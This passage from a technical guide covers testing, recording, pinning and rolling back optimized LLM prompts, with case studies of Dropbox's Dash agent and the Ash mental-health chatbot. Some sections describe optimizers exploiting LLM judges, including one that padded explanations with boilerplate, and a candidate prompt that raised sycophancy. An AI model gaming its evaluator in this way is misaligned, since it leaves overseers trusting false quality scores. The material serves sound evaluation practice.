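Accuracy rose in seven of the nine rows, but only two of the gains are significant at the 5% level in an exact McNemar's test on these counts. Those two are PUPA and IFBench, both with GPT-4.1 Mini. A smaller gain can be significant on a larger test set. Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 mathematics problems (paired *p* = 0.0047). A hand-tuned prompt gained two points on the same problems (*p* = 0.31).

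Some of the churn is noise. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 IFBench items, one outcome changed, compared with ten for the edited prompt in the table. The two prompts came from different seeds, and one repeat is weak evidence, but the edit probably caused most of those ten changes. The study ran each search only once, and its seeds were very basic. For example, the Hearsay seed's task section was a single sentence. A prompt that engineers have adjusted over many months gets more cases right than such a seed, so a rewrite can break more of them.

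Mitra and Mahmud also tested whether the list of repaired and broken items makes the proposer model's edits less disruptive. They ran the Hearsay search five times with the list and five times without it. With the list, 3.1 of the 25 training items changed outcome per round, compared with 5.2 without it, and the net gain was similar. Test accuracy fell by more than five points either way. The list apparently led to less disruptive edits but not to better prompts.

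For now, a team has to run all the items to find out which ones a prompt change will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal that would predict such failures across several model updates and six benchmarks. Neither the model's confidence nor any other single signal worked throughout, though prompt changes may behave differently from model updates.

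### Test items that reach the optimizer

All these comparisons assume that the optimizer has never seen the test items. Mitra and Mahmud measured the effect of showing 64 Hearsay test items to an earlier version of their optimizer. With the items withheld, two rounds of optimization raised the number of correct answers from 44 to 47 (73.4%). When the proposer model received them as feedback, the number rose to 61 (95.3%).

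The 14 additional correct answers are not evidence that the prompt would do better on new statements. This was one run on one task, so the size of the effect will vary. Still, a company that saw only the second figure would think it had gained 27 points, when the fair test showed a gain of fewer than five.

Test data is more likely to leak by accident than on purpose. The same ticket may appear in both the test set and the data given to the optimizer under different ID numbers, or an engineer may read the test failures and then adjust the metric. A coding agent used as the proposer could also find the test file if it can search the folder that contains it.

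Searching the finished prompt for copied text catches only the most obvious leaks. Mitra and Mahmud looked for eight-word sequences that their main prompts shared with the data and found none in 16 of 19 prompts, but they point out that the search can't detect a paraphrase. It is safer to store the test set where the optimizer can't access it and to log every use.

A failed test also uses up the data. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, treat any repair after a failed check as a new attempt that generally needs new data. They simulated 100 model updates that were all slightly too harmful to release. Testing each at the 5% level and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials, which is the lucky-winner problem at the last check before release. Choosing one candidate on development data and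 testing only that one kept the rate within the 5% target.

### Repeat runs, output limits and parsers

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between runs of the same prompt prediction noise. Data noise is the error that comes from testing on one particular sample of questions. With *n* items and *K* runs of each prompt on every item, the standard error of the paired difference is

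$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pred}}/K}{n}}.$$

Suppose the company runs the incumbent twice on its 500 tickets and 20 outcomes change. If the candidate varies as much, prediction noise accounts for about 20 of the 50 changes in the earlier example. Running each prompt five times would reduce the standard error from 1.41 points to 1.17. Repeated runs help more when most of the noise is prediction noise, which Wang found to be typical in comparisons between models. On a test of 164 coding problems, separate averages had to differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowered that threshold to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs lowered it to between 2 and 4.

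Repeating a test doesn't help if its setup differs from the product's. Both prompts have to run with the product's output limit and parser. A higher limit in testing would have hidden the truncated answers in Han and Kim's study. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, counted a response as valid JSON only if the whole response parsed. Under a minimal prompt, the small model Llama 3 8B passed none of 30 data-extraction cases, often because it added code-block markers or explanations. With a prompt that stressed the output format, it passed 28. A test that stripped the extra text could have missed much of this improvement, but the strict test would exaggerate the gain if the product strips that text.

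### Rare and costly cases

Commey's experiment also shows how a combined average can hide a serious loss. Adding a set of generic rules to the prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, had these effects:

| Task (30 cases each) | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 4 | 22 |
| Answering from sources, with citations | 26 | 9 |
| Following instructions | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 50 | 48 |

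The total hardly changes, even though the number of successful source-based answers falls by two-thirds. Commey wrote these prompts by hand, but an optimizer that scored them on the total would rate the two versions nearly equal.

In the ticket example, the 30 repairs might all be minor tickets that the incumbent had marked P2 instead of P3, while the 20 breaks include five outages that the candidate marks P3. The company therefore needs a separate result for outages. If 4% of its tickets are P1, a random sample of 500 would contain only about 20. Even if the candidate gets all 20 right, its true error rate on P1 tickets could be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit). With 300 P1 tickets and no errors, the limit would be 1%. The company should collect extra P1 tickets and report their results separately from the overall average.

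Some failures should have their own release gate. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes tests with deliberately damaged prompts for handling support tickets. One damaged prompt raised the routing score by 0.07 but lowered policy compliance by 0.08. It failed the release gates, though it would have passed a gate that checked only routing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of high-value cases, including past failures, after every prompt change. This is especially useful after optimization, because the optimizer may have deleted the line that fixed an old fault.

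### A margin for acceptable losses

A rule that allows no regressions is unworkable, since even an unchanged prompt can fail it through noise. A non-inferiority margin, ε, instead states the largest average loss that the company will accept on a given kind of case. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways of applying it. If *D̂* is the candidate's measured gain, σ its standard error and *z* 1.645, the company could release the candidate when

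$$\begin{aligned}
\hat D &\ge -\varepsilon && \text{(the measured loss is within the margin)}\\
\hat D+z\sigma &\ge -\varepsilon && \text{(the test has not detected harm)}\\
\hat D-z\sigma &\ge -\varepsilon && \text{(the test has ruled out a larger loss)}
\end{aligned}$$

The second rule becomes easier to pass as the data get noisier, because a noisy test rarely detects a difference. Suppose a candidate is truly 20 points worse, the margin is five points and the standard error is ten. The candidate would pass the second rule 56% of the time and the third less than 0.1% of the time.

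The first rule is common but weak. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated a gate that passes any candidate whose score is no more than three points below the incumbent's. With 20 to 200 items, it passed 29% to 42% of candidates that were truly worse. A gate based on estimated probabilities still passed 22% to 35%, perhaps partly because it didn't pair the items.

In the 500-ticket example, the third rule gives a lower limit of 2 − 1.645 × 1.41, or about −0.3 points. With a margin of one point, the candidate passes. The company has good evidence that the new prompt is less than a point worse overall, though it has not shown that the prompt is better. That evidence may be enough if the new prompt is cheaper to run or easier to maintain.

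This protection takes a lot of data. If the two prompts are equally good but 10% of outcomes change, a group with a three-point margin needs nearly 700 tickets to have an 80% chance of passing. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on small image classifiers with 35 to 37 test images per class, it kept the incumbent every time. Requiring every group to pass needs no statistical correction for the number of groups, but each additional group gives a good candidate another chance to fail. A company might therefore set margins only for a few groups that matter and collect enough tickets for each.

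Small losses can also add up over several releases, so the company should occasionally compare the current prompt with a fixed older version. A release rule for model updates in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) requires a significant gain on a paired test and allows accuracy to fall by no more than five points on any earlier release's test set. Any check that nobody has run counts as failed.

### Dropbox's chat agent

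Dropbox's Dash chat agent answers questions using a company's documents, messages and meeting notes. In June 2026, Jumani and Meyerzon described how Dropbox optimized the agent's system prompt.

Human evaluators first labeled a sample of internal chats, including traces of the agent's searches and other tool calls. They assessed whether the agent had followed the user's intent, given a relevant answer, used its tools well, obeyed its instructions and chosen the right context. They also explained their scores in notes and assigned failure codes, such as stale evidence or unsupported claims.

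Engineers then used GEPA and MIPROv2 to bring the judges' scores closer to the human ones. Some judges got completely new instructions, while others needed only a specific correction, for example because they gave high scores to answers based on outdated information.

The team then used the calibrated judges in a second search, this time for a better system prompt. In each round, they ran a candidate prompt on past internal chats. The judges scored the new responses, and GEPA used their scores and reasons to propose the next edit. Replaying old chats is realistic and puts no user at risk, but it works less well for long conversations, because a user's later messages respond to the old agent's answers and may not make sense after different ones. Jumani and Meyerzon don't explain how the team handled this.

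Automated checks covered each candidate's structure, completeness, size and caching behaviour. Caching affects cost because model providers often charge less for the opening part of a prompt if it is identical in every request. An edit that put text that varies between requests near the top could make every chat more expensive without affecting the judges' scores.

The team compared each new prompt with the production prompt on the same examples and used statistical tests to check whether the differences could be due to chance. The loop produced six candidates in its first two weeks, while engineers had made five changes by hand in the previous month.

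After the launch, Dropbox reported 26% fewer incomplete answers and 13% fewer missed key aspects of users' requests, with improvements appearing within 24 hours. Total token use fell by 5.4% and the average response was 9.8% shorter, so the agent probably didn't improve by padding its answers.

The percentages are relative, and Jumani and Meyerzon don't give the starting rates. A 26% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of answers to 14.8%, or from 2% to about 1.5%. They also leave out how many human labels and replayed chats there were, and how many chats got worse. They don't say whether the final comparison used chats that GEPA had not already worked on, or who or what counted the incomplete answers after launch.

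### One judge for search and approval

If the judges also counted the incomplete answers after launch, they were used to guide the search, help approve its result and measure its success. Suppose a judge tends to rate answers as complete when they begin by listing every part of the question. GEPA could find a prompt that makes the agent write such lists. Both the comparison with the old prompt and the launch figures would then show a gain, even if the answers were no more complete. Testing on more chats would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this error. Wahi's optimizer exploited a judge in this way by filling explanations with boilerplate.

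Calibrating a judge on human labels reduces this risk, but a small set of labels can make the judge look better than it is. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 folders of code until it matched the reference ratings exactly on 80% of them. It matched on 51.9% of the full set of 54. A model calibrated on human ratings supplied the other 39 reference ratings, so the second figure only partly measures agreement with people. Such small sets are not unusual. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge tuned with DSPy on 20 labelled samples and checked on ten.

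The labels also come from evaluators scoring the old agent's answers. The new prompt may produce kinds of answers that no evaluator has scored, and the optimizer keeps prompts whose answers the judge scores highly. The judge's errors on these new kinds of answers will therefore tend to favour the new prompt.

Better instructions for the judge may not solve the problem. In Wahi's tests, four rounds of changes to the scoring rules did not improve exact agreement. The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that leaked memory until it crashed, while a human expert gave it 1. However, requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

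A second judge that played no part in the search can check the result with little compute, because it can score saved outputs without running the task model again. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used this method to test for "judge circularity", in which a prompt scores well because the same model guided the search and graded the result. Judges from other model families still ranked the new optimizer's prompts above a rival's, so the original judge's bias didn't explain the difference. However, models from different families can share a weakness, and they can also disagree for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), prompts optimized for a lenient judge did better with a strict judge than prompts optimized for a strict judge did with a lenient one.

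The strongest check before launch is to have people score the old and new answers to the same chats without knowing which is which. A modest sample can correct the judges' estimate. Let *J* be the gain according to the judges and *H* the gain according to people. The corrected gain is

$$J_{\text{all chats}}+\big(H_{\text{sample}}-J_{\text{sample}}\big).$$

If the judges find a gain of eight points on 2,000 chats, and people find only three points on a random 200 of those chats where the judges also find eight, the corrected gain is three points. Its precision depends mostly on the 200 chats that people scored. Jumani and Meyerzon mention no new human scoring of the prompt they launched, though the evaluators who labelled the first chats could have done it. Those evaluators could also have read the chats that the judges counted as repaired, where their mistakes in the new prompt's favour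 are most likely to show.

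## Recording, pinning and recompiling an optimized prompt

Suppose the ticket company releases a prompt that has passed its tests, and six months later an engineer wants to know why it rates every failed login as P3. If a colleague had written that rule, the engineer could ask them, but an optimizer wrote it, so the reason is lost unless the team saved the failures that led to the rule and the scores that justified keeping it.

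You can tell little about why a version won from its wording alone. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which merged prompts GEPA would accept from their text, using 16 features that included shared vocabulary and a language model's ratings. Their predictions scored at most 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Old prompts saved without their scores are therefore a poor record of a search.

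### Why a second search gives a different prompt

Rerunning the optimizer won't recover the missing history. GEPA randomly selects its mini-batches and the candidate to revise, and uses a language model to write new wording. Zhao and colleagues ran GEPA without Merge using three random seeds per task (a seed is a number that fixes a program's own random draws). On HotpotQA, the standard deviation of the test scores was 4.0 points with both GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 8B. On IFBench, it was 0.8 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 2.2 with Qwen3 8B.

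With a standard deviation of four points, two searches would differ by at least five points more than a third of the time. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and *ESPO* (2026) reports a smaller one for GEPA, averaging 1.81 points over seven benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, if the ticket company corrects some labels, recompiles once and gains three points, it can't tell whether the labels or the seed caused the gain.

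Fixing the random seed doesn't make the models' answers repeatable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks changed between pass and fail across two identical runs at temperature 0. Those tasks take many steps, so small differences can build up. Short answers can be much more stable. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers in three runs on a set of chess puzzles.

Even a low rate of variation is enough to divert a search. The 39-round search in DSPy's tutorial scored three messages before and after each edit, or 234 runs. If 1% of those scores would differ on a repeat, the chance that all of them agree is

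$$0.99^{234}\approx 10\%.$$

If a single score changes, the optimizer can keep a different candidate, and every later revision then starts from a different text. The calculation leaves out the validation runs and the proposer model's wording, which both make an exact repeat even less likely.

### What to record

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Seed prompt | Which instructions did people write, and which did the optimizer add? |
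| Task model and proposer model, with exact versions | Which model's scores selected the text, and which model wrote it? |
| Optimizer version and settings | What could the search change, and how long did it run? |
| Random seed | Which of several similar searches produced the text? |
| Data snapshot | Which tickets could have shaped a rule, and which did the team hold back? |
| Metric code, including any judge's model and prompt | What raised the score? |
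| Rejected candidates and their scores | How many attempts did the winner beat, and has the team already tried this wording? |
| Approver | Who accepted the remaining faults, and what had they read? |

The record should cover every search, including discarded ones, because each search is another chance for a prompt to score well by luck. It should also include the search settings, which can affect scores. When Zhao and colleagues limited the proposer model to 2,000 tokens per response, Qwen3 8B's test scores fell by an average of 3.5 points across four tasks, although some of that drop could be seed noise.

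Here is an invented record for the ticket company, including the test results from the earlier example:

```yaml
prompt: ticket-severity, version 7 (replaces version 6)
file: ticket-severity-v7.json
fingerprint: sha256 4be19c... (full value in release log)
seed_prompt: version 1, "Label the ticket P1, P2 or P3."
task_model: small-model-2026-05-12, temperature 0, 400-token output cap
proposer_model: large-model-2026-08-03, temperature 1
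optimizer: GEPA in DSPy 3.1.0, Merge off, mini-batches of 3
budget: 3 searches, at most 2,000 scored runs each
random_seeds: 11, 12, 13 (version 7 came from 12)
development_data: tickets-2026-08 v3, 60 training and 240 validation
test_data: tickets-2026-09 v1, 500 random tickets and 300 extra P1
metric: severity_match.py, commit a81f3d2
application_code: commit c07b9e4
candidates: 96 proposed, 78 rejected on mini-batches, 18 scored in full
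candidate_log: runs/severity-2026-09/
test_result: 30 repaired, 20 newly broken, +2.0 points
release_rule: rule out a loss above 1 point (lower limit -0.3, passed)
p1_result: 3 repaired, 0 newly broken
known_fault: rates some billing outages P2
read_in_full_by: R. Osei, support engineer, 14 September 2026
approved_by: M. Lind, head of support, 15 September 2026
rollback_to: version 6, last tested on this task model 12 September 2026
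```

The fingerprint is a string computed from the file's contents. Changing one character produces a different string, so an engineer can check that the file in production is the one R. Osei read.

GEPA's *Experiment Tracking with WandB and MLflow* describes a candidate log, a table with one row per proposal, accepted or rejected. Each row holds the scores before and after the edit, the full request to the proposer model and the model's raw response. To answer the question about failed logins, the engineer can find the row in which the login rule first appeared and read the tickets that prompted it. Because those tickets contain customers' data, the company has to include the log and any tagged demonstrations when handling deletion requests.

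### What current tools save

DSPy's saved file also records the Python and DSPy versions. It contains enough information to run the prompt but not to explain it. For reproducibility, DSPy's deployment page refers developers to MLflow, an open-source tool for recording machine-learning experiments.

According to *DSPy Optimizer Autologging*, MLflow can save the optimizer's settings, the datasets, and the intermediate programs with their scores. But the two options that do this, `log_compiles` and `log_evals`, are off by default. A team that turns on logging without them gets traces of ordinary program calls but no history of candidates, and may not notice until after the search. GEPA's own tracking also has to be switched on before the run.

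MLflow's *Optimize Prompts* describes a function, `optimize_prompts`, that takes a prompt from a registry (a store of numbered versions) and returns the improved text as a registered version. By default, MLflow logs the initial and final scores, the optimizer's name and parameters, and links to the new versions. Because the team chooses the task model in its own code, it has to record that model separately.

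Snowflake keeps more of the record because a search can't start without a versioned dataset and an experiment specification that names the metric, the task models, the proposer model, the algorithm and the budget. The experiment stores the original function's results under `SEED` and the candidates' results under names such as `ITER_22`. To deploy a candidate, the team creates a function from that experiment and run. According to Snowflake's release notes, the feature became generally available on 16 November 2026.

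In a Snowflake tutorial, the deployed result is a separate function, `TRIAGE_TICKET_V2`, next to the original `TRIAGE_TICKET`, although the tutorial calls it a "new function version". The application therefore has to call the new name. Reusing the old name with `CREATE OR REPLACE` would overwrite the definition needed for a rollback.

The table shows what each tool stores without extra work, according to its documentation. The MLflow logging column assumes that both options are on.

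| Item | DSPy saved file | MLflow logging for DSPy | MLflow `optimize_prompts` | Snowflake experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seed prompt | No | If the optimizer scores it | Yes, as an earlier version | Yes |
| Task model | DSPy's pages disagree | Depends on DSPy's file | No | Yes |
| Proposer model | No | Not listed | With the optimizer's parameters | Yes |
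| Optimizer settings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random seed | No | Only if it is a logged setting | Only if it is a logged setting | Not listed |
| Data | Demonstrations only | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Metric code | No | Scores only | Scores only | Metric's name |
| Rejected candidates | No | Those it evaluates | Not listed | Scored candidates |
| Approver | No | No | No | Not listed |

The metric's code is the most serious omission, because a score means little if nobody knows what it measured. It is enough to keep the code in version control and add its commit number to the record. Databricks' *Prompt Registry reference* documents a registration function with fields for a name, the text, a commit message and free-form tags. A team can put the commit number, the dataset version and the approver in the tags. Langfuse's *How to organize, version, and test hundreds of prompts* describes audit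 logs, available on its enterprise plans, that show who put a version into service, though that may not be the person who read the prompt.

### Pinning the text

Pinning a prompt means making the application load one fixed version that nobody can edit. Databricks describes a common arrangement in which each numbered version is permanent and an alias such as "production" points to one of them. A team releases a version by moving the alias to it.

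Pinning doesn't require a reproducible search. The ticket company can serve version 7 for years even if no search ever finds that text again. But a colleague could still move the alias by mistake, even if the company has complete logs of the search, so the company should restrict who can move it.

Some settings can undo the pin without anyone noticing. MLflow's examples include code that loads a prompt's `@latest` version. Since `optimize_prompts` registers its result as a new version, an application written this way could start serving an unreviewed prompt as soon as the search ends. In Langfuse, a prompt can include a shared block of text, such as a compliance notice, by referring to its "production" label. If someone moves that label, every prompt that includes the block this way changes but keeps its own version number. Referring to the block by version number prevents this.

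DSPy saves a field's description, but when it loads the file, it takes the field's name and type from the application's current code. Renaming `ticket` to `message` could therefore change the text the model receives, even if the saved file is identical. The task model can also change, because a saved program runs on whichever model the developer configures. DSPy's introductory guide presents this as an advantage, but it is also a risk if the prompt was optimized for a different model. Langfuse can store the model's name and settings with each version of the prompt.

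The company can catch most of these cases by saving the complete requests that its application sends for a few invented tickets, including the model's name, and comparing them with new ones at every deployment.

### What rollback restores

Rolling back moves the alias to the previous version, which restores that version's text and any settings stored with it. The change isn't quite immediate, because Langfuse's software caches each prompt locally for 60 seconds by default. The first request after that still gets the cached copy while the software fetches the current version. A quiet server may therefore use the faulty prompt for its next ticket, even if that ticket arrives long after the 60 seconds are up.

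The mislabelled tickets stay wrong until someone finds and corrects them, and any reports or training data built from the wrong labels need correcting too. Langfuse can link each response to the prompt version that produced it, which makes the affected tickets easy to list. Without that link, the company has to search by time and will include some tickets that the old prompt handled correctly.

Rolling back to an old prompt does not restore the conditions in which it passed its tests. The refund policy may have changed, or the code may now expect a different output format. The company should run the old version through its current tests before relying on it as a fallback, and again whenever the task model changes.

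### When the task model changes

Model providers retire old models, and a team can't roll back to a retired one. *Prompt Migration* (2025) warns that prompts can become less effective when the underlying model changes. Optimized prompts may be especially vulnerable, because the optimizer selected their wording based on its effect on one model.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured how well optimized prompts transfer between models. They ran six optimizers on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles for the searches and another 559 for the tests. They then ran the best prompt found for each of seven models, unchanged, on the other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

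A large gain on one model did not predict a gain on others. The prompt with the largest gain, optimized for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a model that only chooses from a list of legal moves, raised accuracy on all seven other models, by between 0.2 and 3.1 points. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise, and the researchers picked the prompts by their scores on the same test puzzles, which inflates the original gains.

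Results on other tasks vary even more. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, a prompt optimized for Gemini made Qwen3 8B miss most of the errors it should have corrected. The table compares that case with one from the chess study and one from Agrawal and colleagues. The grammar score, F0.5, penalizes wrong corrections more than missed errors.

| Task model | Task | Starting prompt | Optimized for this model | Optimized for another model |
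|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chess puzzles (% solved) | 14.5 | 16.3 | 17.6 (for Jev 1.13) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Six GEPA tasks (average %) | 53.0 | 65.2 | 62.0 (for Qwen3 8B) |
| Qwen3 8B | Grammar correction (F0.5) | 50.7 | 52.3 | 23.6 (for Gemini) |

The grammar comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Qwen3 8B ran its own prompt on batches of five sentences, the size that worked best for it, but ran the Gemini prompt on batches of fifteen.

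Moving a prompt to another model also changes individual answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimized system prompts between models and tested them on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points, but about one answer in ten changed.

Moving a prompt to another model may be safer within the same model family. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) found prompts that made Qwen3-1.7B write more varied and original responses, and these prompts had the same effect on two Qwen models roughly 20 times larger. Prompts from a Llama and a Mistral model, when tried on Qwen3-1.7B, achieved only 64–67% of the gain in variety that its own prompts did. These results come from one dataset, and family is not the only factor. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the worked examples in prompts separately for each of six models. The examples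 shortened for Gemma 2 9B worked on all five other models, while those shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B worked on none of the others.

#### Keep, recompile or return to the seed

When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the company can keep the optimized prompt, run the optimizer again for the new model, or go back to the seed prompt. It should test all three on the same tickets, because these studies give no way to predict which will perform best.

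**Keeping the text** takes the least work, and people have already read it. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 usually still beat the initial prompts on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, though by a smaller margin. For the ticket company, rules that define P1 will probably remain useful because they are facts about its business, but rules that correct one model's formatting may not.

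**Returning to the seed** can be the better choice when those habits make up much of the prompt. *APO-DD* (2026) optimized prompts for separating interleaved chat messages into conversations. One set of optimized prompts consistently improved results on Qwen3.5-9B but mostly scored below the seed on Gemma-4-12B. Recompiling might not have helped either, since some models gain nothing from optimization. In the chess study, none of the six optimizers raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average, and BootstrapFewShot lowered it from 31.7% to 23.2%.

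**Recompiling** makes the most sense when the company has good labels. Dropbox did it when moving its relevance judge from o3 to gpt-oss-120b. A new search produces new text, so the company has to review and test it like any other release. Starting from the short seed may work better than from the old optimized prompt. *ESPO*, which presents a rival optimizer, reports that GEPA kept adding minor rules to prompts that were already good, without making them more accurate.

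A team without labels can use the old model's answers as targets. MLflow's *Auto-rewrite Prompts for New Models (Experimental)* recommends collecting outputs from at least 20 to 50 varied inputs, then optimizing the new model's prompt until its outputs match them. This preserves the old model's mistakes along with its familiar behaviour. If the old model labelled 85% of tickets correctly, a prompt that reproduced its labels exactly would score 100% for agreement. A prompt that labelled 90% correctly could agree with the old model on at most 95% of tickets, so the optimizer would choose the less accurate prompt.

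Before the old model goes offline, the company should run it on every test ticket and save the answers. With those answers, it can still count the tickets that each of the three options fixes or breaks after the old model is gone.

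## Compiling offline or optimizing continuously

In compile-then-review, the team runs the optimizer offline, then checks and freezes one result before release. The ticket company could work this way and leave version 7 of its prompt in service until a model retires or a policy changes. Or it could use continuous optimization, in which each week's tickets are used to produce the candidates for the next version.

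Many systems fall between offline compiling and continuous optimization. They differ in what starts a run, whose data it uses, who approves the result and how long a version stays in service. The two best-documented continuous systems are LinkedIn's customer-support agent and Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, the company behind SAGE. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the LinkedIn agent.

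| Practice | What starts a run | Whose data | Who approves | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile once, then review | An engineer | Stored, labelled examples | A person who has read the prompt and the test results | Often months |
| Recompile on a trigger | A retired model, a new policy or a drop in quality | Stored examples plus a recent sample | The same person | Until the next trigger |
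| Scheduled cycles (LinkedIn) | The calendar, about once a week, or a content update or regression | Past support chats and records of live use | Automated checks, then a staged rollout | Until a later candidate passes |
| Live tests (Ash) | The next cycle | Conversations with the current prompt | Clinicians, safety gates and a test on users | Until a candidate wins a 48-hour test |

People can keep a veto even when live results determine which candidate is used. In *AgenticRecTune* (2026), agents propose settings for a recommendation system, and a person must review them before a live test starts. In *A/B Agent* (2026), experts can block a recommendation strategy that puts the system at risk, but they don't edit it or judge whether it will work. Neither system tunes prompts, but Ash divides the work in much the same way.

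### The case for each practice

The best argument for compile-then-review is that users get the same prompt that people checked. The team can choose the examples, remove personal details, keep a clean test set and have an expert read the whole prompt. They don't have to test prompts on customers. Fewer releases also mean fewer chances to miss a fault. If each release has a 2% chance of a serious fault that the checks miss, the chance of at least one in a year is 4% with two releases and 65% with weekly ones.

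The best argument for continuous optimization is that a frozen prompt can perform worse over time even if nobody edits it. At LinkedIn, product launches change the help pages, the search index is refreshed, and the models and tools change. According to Wang and colleagues, revising a prompt by hand for a single line of business could take weeks. Optimizing weekly can also fix a fault that would otherwise stay in production for months.

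Some tasks have no correct answers to compile a prompt against. Two therapists, for example, might reply differently to the same message, and both replies could be good. Live use at least shows how people respond, and it supplies new conversations for each optimization cycle, which Zhu and colleagues expect to reduce overfitting.

### Eight cycles on a mental-health chatbot

In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported eight cycles in which SAGE rewrote Ash's system prompt, which contains its conversational strategies and safety protocols. Each cycle had the same steps:

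1. The company collected conversations that users had with the current prompt, typically thousands of them.
2. SAGE's agents looked for recurring faults and wrote complete new prompts. A run took about an hour and cost $66 on average.
3. Clinical experts read every candidate and either admitted or rejected it.
4. For about 48 hours, randomly chosen groups of users received the current prompt or one of up to three admitted candidates. This is an A/B test, and each prompt in it is an arm.
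5. An automated pipeline checked the chatbot's messages for safety violations and for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A candidate that did worse than the current prompt on either measure could not win.
6. Among the remaining candidates, the one with the largest gain in next-day retention, the share of users who returned the following day, became the new prompt. If none had gained, the current prompt stayed.

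A separate monitor ran during each test and could withdraw a prompt automatically if the chatbot followed its crisis protocols less reliably.

The clinicians did not edit any candidate during the eight cycles. This made their job manageable, but they had to accept or reject each candidate whole, even if only one line was bad. Nineteen candidates reached users in those cycles. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many the clinicians rejected, but it would be five if SAGE wrote three per cycle, as it did in the benchmarks.

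#### The barred candidate

In cycle 4, the gates excluded a candidate that told Ash to be brief. The table gives the share of the chatbot's messages that the pipeline flagged.

| Prompt in cycle 4 | Safety violations (%) | Sycophancy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 0.018 | 2.72 |
| Conversational brevity | 0.010 | 13.78 |
| Affirm what is | 0.025 | 2.16 |
| Depth pacing and jargon ban (promoted) | 0.014 | 2.41 |

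The brevity prompt had an acceptable retention result and the fewest safety violations, so a gate that checked only safety would have passed it. Perhaps its replies were too short to do much more than agree.

Clinicians had approved this prompt too, as they had to approve every candidate before it reached users. An instruction to be brief looks harmless, and its effect on sycophancy showed only in the chatbot's replies. The gate kept the prompt from becoming permanent, but some users had already talked to the chatbot with this prompt for up to two days. If the company had first run each candidate on simulated or past conversations, it might have found the problem before any user encountered it.

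Promoted prompts had safety violations in at most 0.04% of messages, and their sycophancy rates stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%. The accuracy of these rates depends on the pipeline, for which Zhu and colleagues report no error rate.

### How much retention improved

The table shows the result for each promoted prompt. All gains are relative, so if 40% of users had returned before, a 5% gain would raise the figure to 42%. The chance of a real gain is the estimated probability that the new prompt is better than the old one.

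| Cycle | Promoted change | Measured gain (%) | Standard error | Chance of a real gain | Adjusted gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial SAGE prompt | 5.91 | 5.00 | 0.88 | 1.63 |
| 2 | First-session depth pacing | 2.45 | 2.74 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| 3 | None | – | – | – | 0 |
| 4 | Depth pacing and jargon ban | 1.52 | 4.46 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| 5 | Honest over agreeable | 5.12 | 2.43 | 0.98 | 2.56 |
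| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | 1.77 | 2.42 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| 7 | Vary moves across turns | 3.09 | 2.16 | 0.92 | 1.91 |
| 8 | Active identity construction | 6.53 | 3.07 | 0.98 | 2.53 |

Only cycles 5 and 8 passed the 95% threshold on their own. Multiplying the measured gains gives the naive total:

$$1.0591\times1.0245\times1.0152\times1.0512\times1.0177\times1.0309\times1.0653\approx1.294,$$

or 29.4%. This is too high, because each cycle promoted the candidate with the highest measured result, and luck helps to produce high results in live tests just as it does in offline searches.

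Zhu and colleagues corrected for this with empirical-Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each measured gain toward the average of all candidates. The noisier the measurement, the stronger the pull. For a measured gain δ with standard error *s*, the adjusted gain is

$$\hat\theta=\hat\mu+b(\delta-\hat\mu),\qquad b=\frac{\hat\tau^2}{\hat\tau^2+s^2}.$$

Here μ̂ is the average effect of a candidate and τ̂ is the estimated spread of the true effects. From all 19 candidates, including the losers, Zhu and colleagues estimated an average of 1.02% and a spread of 1.88 points. For cycle 8,

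$$b=\frac{1.88^2}{1.88^2+3.07^2}=\frac{3.53}{12.96}\approx0.27,$$

$$\hat\theta\approx1.02+0.27\times(6.53-1.02)\approx2.5\%.$$

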